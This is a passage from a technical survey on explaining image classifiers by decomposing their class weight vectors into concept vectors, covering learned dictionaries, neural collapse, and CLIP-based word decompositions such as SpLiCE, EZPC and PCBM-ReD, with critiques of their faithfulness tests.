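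For centred weights, I would therefore allow negative coefficients. "Goldfish: −0.7 wheel" means that wheels count for less in the goldfish class than in the average class. Overlapping concepts can still cancel, so signed coefficients work best with a dictionary without near-duplicates such as wheel and tyre.

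## Can the concepts be learned instead of supplied?

Zhou and colleagues needed hand-annotated images for every concept vector, and their decompositions still left large residuals. A dictionary that people compile in advance misses anything the classifier relies on that they didn't label. The alternative is to learn the concept vectors from the classifier itself. Learned vectors have no names, so someone has to name them afterwards by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly.

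### Fitting concepts to a finished head

Let $C$ again hold the concept vectors as its columns, and let $s_k$ list the coefficients of class $k$. The earlier methods searched for $s_k$ with $C$ fixed. Learning both, for all $K$ classes at once, means solving

$$\min_{C,\,s_1,\dots,s_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \lVert w_k - C s_k \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i s_{k,i} \Big) \quad \text{with } s_{k,i} \ge 0 \text{ and } \lVert q_i \rVert \le 1$$

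Without the limit on length, longer concept vectors would allow smaller coefficients, and the penalty would lose its effect.

The usual approach alternates between the two unknowns. Li and colleagues use such an algorithm on image features, and the same steps would work on class weight vectors:

1. Hold the concept vectors fixed and find the best non-negative coefficients for each class.
2. Pick one concept. For each class that uses it, subtract the contributions of all the other concepts from the class vector.
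3. Replace the concept with the single direction that best fits these remainders, and update its coefficients at the same time.
4. Do the same for the other concepts, then return to step 1.

If coefficients could have either sign, the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation, would give the best direction in step 3. Requiring non-negative coefficients makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Li and colleagues start from the SVD direction, choose between it and its opposite, and set any remaining negative coefficients to zero.

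The result can depend on the starting point. Take three perpendicular directions, hooves = (1, 0, 0), claws = (0, 1, 0) and stripes = (0, 0, 1), and four classes:

- horse = hooves
- cat = claws
- zebra = hooves + stripes
- tiger = claws + stripes

Suppose the dictionary already contains hooves and claws, which stay fixed, and the algorithm learns a third vector with no penalty. If that vector starts at (0.6, 0, 0.8), a blend of hooves and stripes, the zebra fits exactly but the tiger doesn't. One round moves the vector to (0.39, 0, 0.92) and the next to (0.22, 0, 0.98), approaching pure stripes.

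If the algorithm starts from (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which is stripes with some hooves subtracted, the zebra equals 1.75 × hooves + 1.25 × this vector, and the tiger equals 0.75 × hooves + 1 × claws + 1.25 × this vector. Both fits are exact, so the algorithm stops immediately, even though the tiger's combination includes hooves.

### Training the concepts together with the classifier

Instead of approximating finished weights, one can build the factorisation into the classifier and train it on the classification task. Lyu, Zepeda and Pérez (2016), in *Maximum Margin Linear Classifiers in Unions of Subspaces*, did this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to leave a wide gap between the examples on either side of the boundary. Each class has its own yes-or-no classifier, which computes $w_k \cdot a + b_k$ from fixed image features. The weights must have the form $w_k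 = C s_k$, and all classes share $C$. Training minimises the average over classes and images of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,(w_k \cdot a + b_k)\big) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert w_k \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |s_{k,i}|$$

where $y$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and −1 if it doesn't. The first term is zero once the score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1. The second keeps the weights small, and the third favours few concepts.

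This design leaves no residual, because each class vector is defined as a sum of concept vectors. It also measures errors by their effect on classification. Fitting concepts to a finished head instead penalizes equally long errors equally, even if one is in a direction that hardly varies between images and the other is in a direction that determines the predicted class.

Training again alternates between two steps. The algorithm first updates the coefficients and constants for a fixed number of random training images, then updates the dictionary for the same number of images and shortens any concept vector longer than 1. Many coefficients end up close to zero but not exactly zero, so Lyu and colleagues finally delete the smallest ones until a target number remains.

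One variant of the method requires non-negative coefficients. Lyu and colleagues justify this by its effect on training, not on readability. If coefficients can be negative, flipping the sign of a concept vector and all its coefficients gives an equivalent solution, so training has more equivalent solutions to settle in.

They tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of labelled photographs, and on classes from ImageNet, using features from convolutional networks and features learned without labels. They report that their classifiers outperform ordinary support vector machines with the same number of non-zero coefficients, and that several classes share concept vectors that look like attributes. Some vectors also separated varieties within one class. The comparison doesn't count the numbers in the shared dictionary. This is fair for speed when there are many classes, but it overstates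 how well the method compresses the classifiers.

These are separate classifiers on fixed features, not the softmax head of a network, although the same factorisation would work with a softmax loss. The paper also claims to be the first to decompose classifiers rather than features in this way, but there was a close precedent in object detection. Song and colleagues (2012) rebuilt the linear filters of an object detector from a shared dictionary of "sparselets", in one example using 20 of 216 vectors per filter. They did this for speed, since a computer can apply the dictionary to a picture once and reuse the results for every filter. *Discriminatively Activated Sparselets* (Girshick, Song and Darrell, 2013) acknowledges that the speed came with a large loss of accuracy and proposes a new training method to address it.

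Some recent classifiers resemble this design but have no class weight vector to decompose. *ProtoQuant* (2026) learns a list of concept vectors and gives each class sparse, non-negative weights on them. Before applying these weights, it compares every grid cell with every concept and applies a sharp softmax across the concepts, so each cell counts mostly toward the concept it matches best. Because of the softmax, the class score is not a weighted sum of the original features.

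*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) also learns its concepts but allows negative class weights. It interprets a negative weight to mean that the concept rarely occurs with the class. This is easier to understand than "minus a tiger" because each concept score in the paper represents how strongly the concept is present in the picture.

### One concept per class

Nothing so far prevents the dictionary from containing a vector for "zebra". If it has room for one vector per class, every class can be its own concept. The fit is then exact with a single term per class, but the decomposition explains nothing. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) notes the same problem for decompositions of single images, where the sparsest explanation of a cat picture is just "cat".

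The penalty on coefficients makes this worse. Concept vectors have length at most 1, so

$$\lVert w_k \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i s_{k,i} \, q_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_i s_{k,i}$$

The coefficients of a class add up to at least the length of its weight vector, and they equal that length when a single concept points exactly along the vector. For the zebra, the total is 1.41 with one "zebra" concept and 2 with hooves plus stripes. The same inequality applies to the objective of Lyu and colleagues. With at least as many concept vectors as classes, its best solution is one concept per class. If their training finds shared attributes, either there are fewer concept vectors than classes or the search stopped before reaching the best solution.

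They describe their dictionaries as overcomplete, which means that each dictionary has more vectors than there are features. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that would be over 2,048 concepts for 1,000 classes, which is more than enough for the trivial answer.

The dictionary therefore needs fewer vectors than there are classes. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) found that making each class depend on few concepts barely reduced the total number in use, because different classes used different ones. So the total needs its own limit, and the right number is hard to know in advance.

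*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit* avoids the trivial answer by using a hierarchy of categories, such as the WordNet database of word meanings. Its dictionary contains the difference between each category and the one above it, so describing a cat requires adding up all the differences from the top of the hierarchy down to "cat". If the hierarchy places zebra under horse, the difference between them is stripes. But the difference between tiger and cat is also stripes, and the dictionary lists these as two separate entries. The hierarchy doesn't show that distant branches share an attribute, and someone still has to supply it.

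### Four ways to divide a zebra

Suppose the dictionary for the four animals can hold only three vectors, which rules out one concept per class. Non-negative coefficients still allow infinitely many exact answers, including the one with the hoofed tiger. That answer needs seven terms in total, compared with six for hooves, claws and stripes, so it seems natural to choose the dictionary with the fewest terms. This doesn't settle the matter, because four dictionaries reach six terms:

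| Dictionary | Horse | Cat | Zebra | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooves, claws, stripes | hooves | claws | hooves + stripes | claws + stripes |
| zebra, tiger, plainness | zebra + plainness | tiger + plainness | zebra | tiger |
| horse, zebra, clawedness | horse | horse + clawedness | zebra | zebra + clawedness |
| cat, tiger, hoofedness | cat + hoofedness | cat | tiger + hoofedness | tiger |

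Here "plainness" is the stripes vector with its sign reversed, "clawedness" is claws minus hooves, and "hoofedness" is hooves minus claws. The rule against negative coefficients was supposed to exclude subtraction, but these concept vectors already contain it. All four dictionaries reproduce the weights exactly. A person would find some of them strange, but the weights give no reason to prefer the first.

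Adding classes can help narrow the choice of dictionary. If there were a class that consisted of stripes alone, perhaps a barber's pole, the last three dictionaries couldn't produce it without a negative coefficient, so only the first would remain. This suggests that class weights identify a concept most clearly when some class consists of little besides that concept. ImageNet classes are mostly whole objects, so many parts and textures probably have no such class.

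The classifier's probabilities determine even less about the concepts than its weights do, because they depend only on differences between classes. Every difference among the four animals is a combination of stripes and "claws minus hooves", so within these four classes, having claws is the same evidence as lacking hooves.

### Neural collapse

A shared dictionary requires related classes to have related weights. In the toy example, the zebra vector is at 45 degrees to the horse vector and 90 degrees to the cat vector, which suggests that zebras have something in common with horses. Long training can remove such patterns, an effect that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and called neural collapse. According to *MASIL* (2023), the network separates the classes as far as possible, and both the class features and the classifier weights form a simplex.

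A simplex is a figure, such as a regular tetrahedron, in which every corner is equally far from every other. When $K$ class vectors of equal length form a simplex around the origin, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. With four classes, the angles are 109.5 degrees, and the zebra is as far from the horse as from the cat. With 1,000 classes, the angles are 90.06 degrees, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

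In a completely collapsed head, swapping any two classes leaves all the angles between weight vectors unchanged. A dictionary in which zebra and tiger share a vector therefore fits no better than one in which zebra and goldfish share one. The weights alone would contain no information about which classes are related.

Concepts supplied from outside could still appear in several classes, but only weakly. If the class vectors are perpendicular, any one concept accounts for a share of each vector's squared length, and these shares add up to at most 1. A concept that contributes equally to three classes therefore accounts for at most a third of each squared length, which leaves a residual at least about 82% as long as the class vector. With ten classes, the residual is at least about 95% as long.

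The angles between a head's class vectors are easy to check after subtracting the average class vector. The relevant measure is how much the cosines vary, since centring alone fixes their average at $-1/(K-1)$ if the vectors have equal length. If zebra is much closer to horse than to goldfish, the head is not fully collapsed, and its weights still contain structure that a shared dictionary could capture.

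*MASIL*, a method for learning new classes from a few examples, gets its concepts from images instead. It takes random crops of the training images and factorises the crops' features. A crop may show only a hoof or a patch of striped skin, so using crops can separate features that always occur together in the class vector.

### Learning directions from image features

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* learns directions from the cells of the network's final grid. Its method, UIBE, relies on the observation that a patch of a picture rarely fits more than one label, such as car, plane or sky. With good concept vectors, only a few detectors should therefore respond to any one cell.

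Each learned direction $q_i$ gets a detector like those of Zhou and colleagues, with a threshold $b_i$ and a margin width $M_i$:

$$y_i = \sigma\!\left( \frac{q_i \cdot A(x,y) - b_i}{M_i} \right)$$

There are no labels to train against. UIBE instead adjusts all the detectors together to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

- The sparsity loss divides each response by the total for the cell and takes the entropy of these shares. It is low when one detector accounts for most of the total.
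- The maximum activation loss makes the strongest detector's response approach 1.
- The inactive classifier loss penalises a detector that responds to too few cells.
- The maximum margin loss, $1/M_i$, favours a wide margin around each boundary.

The sparsity loss depends only on each detector's share of the total response, so it has to be combined with the second term, the maximum activation loss. Responses of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits. Multiplying all three by 0.35 leaves the entropy unchanged, but no detector then reaches 0.5, so the cell has no concept. The maximum activation loss rises from 0.57 to 2.08. Without the third term, the learned directions matched labelled concepts less well in total than the network's own units did.

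UIBE also requires the directions to be perpendicular. If the directions for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, a car of any colour would count as slightly red. The paper notes that this argument doesn't cover concepts that belong together, such as a car and its wheels. The dictionary also can't hold more perpendicular directions than there are features, for example 512 in ResNet-18.

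To test whether concepts are perpendicular, the paper measured the angles between the 660 vectors it obtained with the labelled method of Zhou and colleagues. In ResNet-18, most pairs were nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 85.7 degrees, but the closest pair was only 45.5 degrees apart. That pair has a dot product of 0.70, which is far too high for the guarantee that matching pursuit finds the right concepts to hold.

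### Tying the directions to the classifier's answer

UIBE's directions describe patterns in the features, which the classifier may or may not use. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024), in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, therefore added a fifth loss. For each cell, it computes how far the features exceed each detector's threshold, $d_i = q_i \cdot A(x,y) - b_i$, and removes the excess:

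$$A'(x,y) = A(x,y) - \sum_i \sigma(5 d_i)\, d_i \, q_i$$

The factor $\sigma(5 d_i)$ is close to 1 for a concept clearly above its threshold and close to 0 for one clearly below, so absent concepts cause almost no change. The rest of the network then classifies the altered features, and the loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable. If removing trees, people and benches from a "park" picture still leaves one class with a high probability, the dictionary lacks something that the classifier uses.

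This loss uses the head only through its probabilities, so it avoids the arbitrary offset that complicates decompositions of the weights.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared each network's own units, UIBE and the new method on three networks. For each direction, they found the best-matching concept in a labelled dataset and measured the overlap on held-out images as intersection over union. The total score adds these overlaps for all directions. The distinct score counts each concept once, at its highest overlap.

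| Network and training data | Score | Units | UIBE | With the fifth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | total | 35.52 | 60.93 | 69.43 |
| | distinct | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | total | 34.72 | 47.58 | 48.96 |
| | distinct | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet-50, Moments in Time (video clips of actions) | total | 90.82 | 124.73 | 131.73 |
| | distinct | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

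Both methods clearly improve on the units of the two ResNets, but the distinct score hardly changes for VGG16. The overlaps remain low. They average only 0.14 for ResNet-18 (a total of 69.43 over 512 directions), so a name such as "wheel" often describes a learned direction only loosely.

Learning the directions requires no labels, but Doumanoglou and colleagues used labelled images to find the best settings. For ResNet-18 and VGG16, they tuned the weights of the losses to raise the distinct score on those images. They reused the ResNet-18 settings for ResNet-50 without further tuning, and the distinct score rose most on ResNet-50, so tuning can't fully explain the gains.

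Labelled concepts still cover a wider range. In the UIBE paper's own comparison, the vectors from Zhou and colleagues' method had a much higher distinct score, partly because there were 660 of them, each with a different label. UIBE had the higher total score because it can give one concept several directions. This may help if wheels seen from the side and from the front produce different features.

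The fifth loss also changed which kinds of concept the directions matched. In ResNet-18, which classifies scenes, directions matching a scene rose from 117 with UIBE to 258, while those matching an object fell from 248 to 174. In ResNet-50, which classifies actions, directions matching an action rose from 140 to 1,082. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this plausible for networks trained on scenes and actions. The change is less helpful to someone who wants to break classes into parts, because they can learn little from a "bedroom" direction about what makes a picture a bedroom.

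Neither paper decomposes the class weight vectors, although perpendicular directions would make this easy. The coefficient of concept $i$ in class $k$ is $q_i \cdot w_k$, whichever other concepts are in the sum, so the best five concepts are the five with the largest positive coefficients. Greedy selection, matching pursuit and the lasso would all choose the same ones. For a scene classifier, though, the largest coefficient of "bedroom" might well belong to a direction that matches bedrooms, which would bring back the trivial answer of one concept per class.

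## Can a vocabulary of words supply the concepts?

Hand-labelled concept vectors need annotated images, and learned ones come without names. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offers named concept vectors without annotation. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture's embedding has a larger dot product with its own caption's embedding than with those of other captions. Running the text encoder on "wheel" gives a concept vector for wheels, and a dictionary of 15,000 words takes one run per word.

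### A class name as a weight vector

CLIP can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. One puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a bus", computes the embedding $t_k$ of the phrase, and scales it to length 1. With the picture's embedding $v$ scaled in the same way, the class score is

$$\text{score}_k = t_k \cdot v$$

This is the usual class score, with $t_k$ as the class weight vector, $v$ as the feature vector and no constant term. The head is therefore a set of text embeddings, one per class. Writing $t_{\text{bus}}$ as a sum of other words' embeddings is a weight decomposition with a dictionary that already exists.

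*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) studies CLIP classifiers tuned with CoOp, a method that replaces the fixed words around the class name with vectors trained on labelled pictures. It decomposes the class embeddings into words before and after tuning and compares the coefficients. The paper has no intervention test, so it shows how the description of a class changes but not whether those words account for the classifier's new answers.

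If the vocabulary contains "bus", the result is again the trivial answer of one concept per class, because the class vector is itself the embedding of a phrase about a bus. The vocabulary must therefore exclude the class name, and probably near-synonyms such as "coach".

### The gap between pictures and words

CLIP's picture and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space. Bhalla and colleagues measured this on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length 1. The average similarity is about 0.3 between two pictures and between two captions, but close to zero between a picture and a caption.

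Suppose a picture of a bus has the embedding (0.7, 0, 0.7) and a picture of a dog has (0, 0.7, 0.7), while the words "bus" and "dog" have (0.7, 0, −0.7) and (0, 0.7, −0.7). The third entry only distinguishes pictures from words. Zero-shot classification still works, because the bus picture has a higher dot product with "bus" (0) than with "dog" (−0.49). But decomposing the picture into words fails. Neither dot product is positive, so the best non-negative sum of words is empty.

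SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues' method for breaking picture embeddings into words, corrects for the gap. It subtracts the average picture embedding from every picture embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then scales the results back to length 1. In the toy example, the average is (0.35, 0.35, 0.7) for pictures and (0.35, 0.35, −0.7) for words, so the bus picture and the word "bus" both become (0.35, −0.35, 0) before scaling. To check that the correction doesn't remove anything important, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average picture embedding into words. The words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general.

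A zero-shot weight vector and the dictionary both come from text, so there is no gap between image and text embeddings to correct. Subtracting the average word vector from every class vector also doesn't change the classifier's predictions, because it shifts every class's score for a given image by the same amount.

But centring the words lets non-negative sums express subtraction. In the toy example, the centred "dog" points exactly opposite to the centred "bus", so adding "dog" amounts to subtracting "bus". In a large vocabulary, the centred words add up to zero before scaling, so minus any one word equals the sum of all the others. If the words span the whole space, non-negative sums can therefore reach every vector in it. Even with negative coefficients ruled out, subtraction can appear as small positive amounts of many unrelated words.

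Adding a word's antonym is not equivalent to subtracting the word. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 words with their antonyms and found an average similarity of 0.72, or 0.14 after centring, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. When they put "not" in front of a word, the phrase still pointed in a similar direction to the word alone, with a similarity of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

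### Short lists of words against random vectors

SpLiCE takes its vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of pictures from the internet. It uses the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates. It then solves the non-negative lasso problem for each picture, with a penalty that usually leaves 5 to 20 words.

Writing a picture as a sum assumes that embeddings add up roughly as the contents of pictures do. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two originals' embeddings. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture, and the fit had a cosine similarity of 0.76. The assumption therefore holds only approximately, even in this simple case.

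The short lists preserve much of the information CLIP uses for classification. With 20 to 35 words per picture, accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on the scene dataset SUN397 and from 92% to 83% on PASCAL VOC 2007. With 512 words, ImageNet accuracy was 55.2%, the same as CLIP's.

That last match isn't evidence about the words, because 15,000 random directions would also produce it. These embeddings have 512 dimensions, and when non-negative sums can reach every vector, 512 terms are always enough. Even short lists of random directions fit better than one might expect. By a rough calculation, the best single match among 15,000 has a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with an arbitrary vector, and a sum of 20 well-chosen ones reaches about 0.65.

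Bhalla and colleagues ran this comparison on real pictures, with 15,000 random vectors in place of the words. The words often fitted no better than the random vectors by cosine similarity, but they gave much higher zero-shot accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that CLIP's embeddings also contain information with no meaning in words, which the vocabulary can't reproduce and the classifier doesn't need.

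The accuracy result is evidence that words capture something random vectors miss, but the comparison favours the words. A zero-shot score is a product with a text embedding, so only errors along the directions in which class names differ can change the answer. Sums of a few words probably reproduce those directions better than random vectors do, even if the words don't describe the picture. Random words would share some of this advantage, so comparing against them would be a harder test.

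SpLiCE's summaries of classes also need care, because they describe the photographs in a dataset rather than the classifier's weights. Averaged over ImageNet's monarch butterfly pictures, the word lists give a high weight to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures of the class do show purple flowers. The zero-shot weight vector for "monarch butterfly" is computed from the name alone, so it would be the same whatever ImageNet's photographs showed.

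### Keeping every word in the score

SpLiCE drops whatever its short list doesn't capture. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, instead keep thousands of concepts and build a new score from them. Their method, EZPC, has one learned vector $A_j$ for each of $m$ concept phrases, such as "has feathers". Its score for class $k$ is

$$\text{score}'_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (t_k \cdot A_j)\,(v \cdot A_j)$$

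A concept contributes a lot when both the class name and the picture match it. Viewed as a weight decomposition, EZPC replaces the class vector $t_k$ with $\sum_j (t_k \cdot A_j)\, A_j$, a sum of concept vectors with no residual. The coefficients can be negative, and nothing in the training makes them sparse.

Training starts with each $A_j$ equal to the embedding $\phi_j$ of its phrase and minimises the sum of two losses. With $d$ as the length of an embedding, the total is

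$$\frac{1}{d\,m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert A_j - \phi_j \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(\text{score}') \,\big\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{score})\big)$$

The matching loss, on the left, keeps each vector close to its phrase. The reconstruction loss, on the right, keeps the new classifier close to CLIP. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Ozdemir and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 1. Larger values raised accuracy slightly, but at 100 the top concepts included unrelated ones.

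They trained on 80% of each dataset's classes and tested on all of them. Each accuracy below is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on the training classes and the accuracy on the remaining classes. All the accuracies use the same CLIP model. The last column shows how often EZPC and CLIP gave the same answer.

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | EZPC | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 40.8% | 27.0% | 40.3% | 80% |
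| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 38.9% | 68.2% | 93% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 7.0% | 46.5% | 84% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 30.0% | 48.1% | 72% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 80% |

SpLiCE does far worse here than in the tests by Bhalla and colleagues, who used a different CLIP model for most of their results. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which may not have suited their model. EZPC comes close to CLIP's accuracy, but on the full ImageNet it gives a different answer from CLIP for more than a quarter of the pictures, so its explanations for those pictures can't explain CLIP's answers.

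The supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* also tests each loss separately on the 100 ImageNet classes. With the original phrase embeddings and no training, accuracy was 1.3% on the 80 training classes and zero on the other 20. The classifier probably gave the same training class for every picture, which would produce these scores. The phrase embeddings all point in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.69, so the class name closest to their average gets the highest score whatever the picture shows.

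With the reconstruction loss alone, accuracy was 69.3%, exactly the same as CLIP's. The accuracies match because EZPC ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does when $AA^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, where $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors. The model has 1,024 dimensions and 4,751 concept vectors, so there are infinitely many ways to meet this condition, and almost all of them are unrelated to the phrases.

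The names therefore depend entirely on the matching loss. After training with both losses, the average similarity between a learned vector and its own phrase was 0.65, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between two different phrases. The supplement presents the 0.65 as evidence that the concepts keep their meaning, but a better check would be whether the learned vector for "feathers" is closer to "feathers" than to the other 4,750 phrases.

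### What removing concepts from EZPC can tell

To test faithfulness, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the ten largest concept contributions from a class's score. This changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, compared with 1.4% when they subtracted ten random contributions. They conclude in the supplement that CLIP itself uses these directions.

The experiment can't show that, because it changes only EZPC's score. Removing the ten largest terms from a sum lowers it more than removing ten random terms, whatever the terms represent, so a version of EZPC with meaningless vectors would pass the same test. Removing the ten concepts that a reader would see also left 83% of predictions unchanged. On average, 490 concepts contributed more than 0.01 to a picture's score, so a list of ten leaves out most of them.

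Some of the lists look doubtful too. For a picture of a train, "a bus lane" contributed the most, and "lots of fire hoses" was also in the top ten. For a maple tree, "a golf course" and "a cemetery on the property" appeared alongside phrases about leaves. The unexpected phrases might reflect typical surroundings, or they might be included because they help the sum reproduce CLIP's score.

Another test compared concepts that fit a bird ("positive") with concepts that don't ("negative"). For the indigo bunting, the positive concept was a blue-gray body and the negative one was a red face. These labels have nothing to do with the sign of a coefficient. Ozdemir and colleagues drew a heatmap for each concept and compared it with the hand-drawn outline of the bird. The heatmaps for positive concepts consistently highlighted the bird, and those for negative concepts hardly matched it.

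This is better evidence for the names than the removal test, since the outlines come from people and not from EZPC's own sum. The test is still coarse, because the outline covers the whole bird, and a "blue-gray body" vector that responded to birds in general would also pass. The people running the test also chose the pairs by hand, and a red face is an easy concept to rule out.

### Choosing words by how well they fit

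A reader might prefer a smaller vocabulary tailored to the pictures. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, propose a way to build one, called PCBM-ReD:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's picture embeddings, which gives a set of unnamed directions.
2. Have a multimodal language model describe the pictures that activate each direction most, and have a second language model turn the descriptions into candidate phrases and score them. Keep the phrases that score above 6 out of 10.
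3. Add phrases one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the total error in rebuilding the picture embeddings. Skip any phrase whose embedding is a sum, with any signs, of those already chosen.
4. Write each picture as a sum of the chosen phrases, discard the residual, and train a linear layer on the rebuilt embedding.

In the final classifier, the weight of phrase $j$ for class $k$ is the product of the class's weight vector and the phrase's embedding. The classifier averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear layer on CLIP's original features. In zero-shot classification, accuracy was 69.73% with the rebuilt embeddings and 69.69% with the original ones.

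These figures are less impressive given how many phrases the decompositions use. Gong and colleagues call them sparse, but their search for the best number of phrases per picture starts at 650, and their CLIP model's embeddings have only 768 dimensions. Any 768 independent vectors, meaningful or not, can rebuild every embedding exactly if the coefficients can be positive or negative. Even 650 random vectors would on average account for 85% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. The zero-shot result therefore mostly shows that the sums have enough terms to approximate the embeddings.

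Gong and colleagues also varied the size of the vocabulary. On the three datasets in this test, accuracy had nearly levelled off at 300 phrases. The phrases they selected always did better than phrases picked at random from the same candidates, but the choice of phrases mattered less in larger vocabularies.

EZPC shows a similar pattern. When Ozdemir and colleagues trained it with random subsets of the 4,751 phrases, it reproduced CLIP's answer for 69% of pictures with 250 phrases, 89% with 1,000 and 92% with 2,000, compared with 93% for the full set. Three random choices of 1,000 phrases gave almost identical figures. If most of the phrases can be removed without much loss, a phrase appears in the explanation partly because it was in the vocabulary, and another phrase could have taken its place.

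These comparisons are closer to a random-word control than random vectors are, but all the subsets come from phrases that a language model identified as relevant to the classes. A stricter control would use phrases about unrelated subjects, such as cooking terms for an aircraft classifier. If cooking terms rebuilt the classifier as well as aircraft terms did, the quality of the fit would not be evidence that its weights combine concepts of aircraft parts.

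In one study, 39 volunteers rated explanations from PCBM-ReD higher than explanations using phrases that a language model had written without seeing the pictures. The volunteers judged whether the phrases described the picture and explained the class. Their ratings measure only plausibility, because someone can rate "black and white plumage" as a good reason to say "horned puffin" without knowing whether the classifier used it.

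### Classifiers without a text encoder

An ordinary ResNet has no text encoder, so its feature space has no ready-made vector for "wheel". In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to find one. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, first has a language model propose visible concepts for a class, normally 25. For "cat", these might include "pointy ears" and "whiskers". A filter removes phrases that overlap with the class name, so that the method doesn't trivially explain a class by its own name.

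To locate the concepts, the method draws a small red circle at each position of a grid over the picture and measures how well CLIP matches the marked picture to each phrase. The results form a matrix $S$, with one row per position and one column per phrase. The classifier's own features at the same positions form a matrix $F$. The method then finds the concept vectors, as the columns of a matrix $Q$, by solving

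$$\min_{Q \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F - S\,Q^\top \rVert^2$$

The method fixes $S$ and learns only $Q$, whereas non-negative matrix factorisation would learn both. Each vector in $Q$ therefore has a name from the start. CLIP determines where each phrase applies, and the classifier's features determine its vector. For a new picture, the method keeps $Q$ and estimates the coefficients from the features, without CLIP.

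The decomposition applies to features, not class weights, but its vectors lie in the right space for decomposing class weights. Because the vectors have no negative entries, a ResNet's negative class weights would stay in the residual.

Akash and colleagues tested Language-Anchored Decomposition on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are put back into the features step by step, and the deletion score measures how far it falls as they are removed. Higher is better for both. Language-Anchored Decomposition scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE, which learns unnamed concepts and adjusts them to the classifier's output, scored 0.952 and 0.939. Naming the concepts therefore lowered the deletion score but not the insertion score.

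The predictions from the rebuilt features also agreed with the original ones for every picture, to three decimal places. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the method learns separate vectors for each class from pictures of that class. The average features of cat pictures alone would probably produce the prediction "cat".

To find out whether the phrases matter, Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed matrix $S$ with learned coefficients. Accuracy stayed the same, but the deletion score fell sharply, so the maps from CLIP lead to directions that matter more to the classifier. The individual names are less certain. On a coarse grid, "whiskers" and "pointy ears" have nearly the same map because both are on the head, so the fit can shift features from one vector to the other with little change in error. Shuffling the phrases among the maps wouldn't change the fit at all, since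 the equation contains only the maps.

### Words for weights inside the image encoder

Words can also describe weights before the last layer. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that move information between patches. In each head, one matrix determines what information moves. The paper's method, SITH, splits this matrix by singular value decomposition into pairs of directions, one the head reads from and one it writes to, each pair with a strength. It then expresses each output direction as a sparse, non-negative sum of word embeddings, after correcting for the gap as SpLiCE does. None of these steps requires images, so the descriptions can't reflect the peculiarities of a particular dataset.

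Many of the lists have an obvious theme. One direction in the last layer of a large CLIP model gives "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another, three layers earlier, gives "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which all seem to be about the number two.

However, the algorithm makes such themes more likely. Gentile and colleagues use matching pursuit with a bonus for words similar to those already on the list, because the ordinary version often gave unrelated words. They found that their version gives more coherent lists, as rated by a language model, but fits somewhat less well. After the first word, though, the bonus favours similar words, so even a random direction would get a fairly coherent list. Coherence is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

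As another check on the lists, they replaced the directions in the last layer with their sums of words. This barely reduced zero-shot accuracy, although even 50 words didn't reproduce every direction closely. They also collected the pictures that best matched each direction and had a second language model rate how well the word lists described them. The ratings were high, especially in the last layer. Neither the words nor the bonus came from these pictures, so this check is harder to pass by accident.

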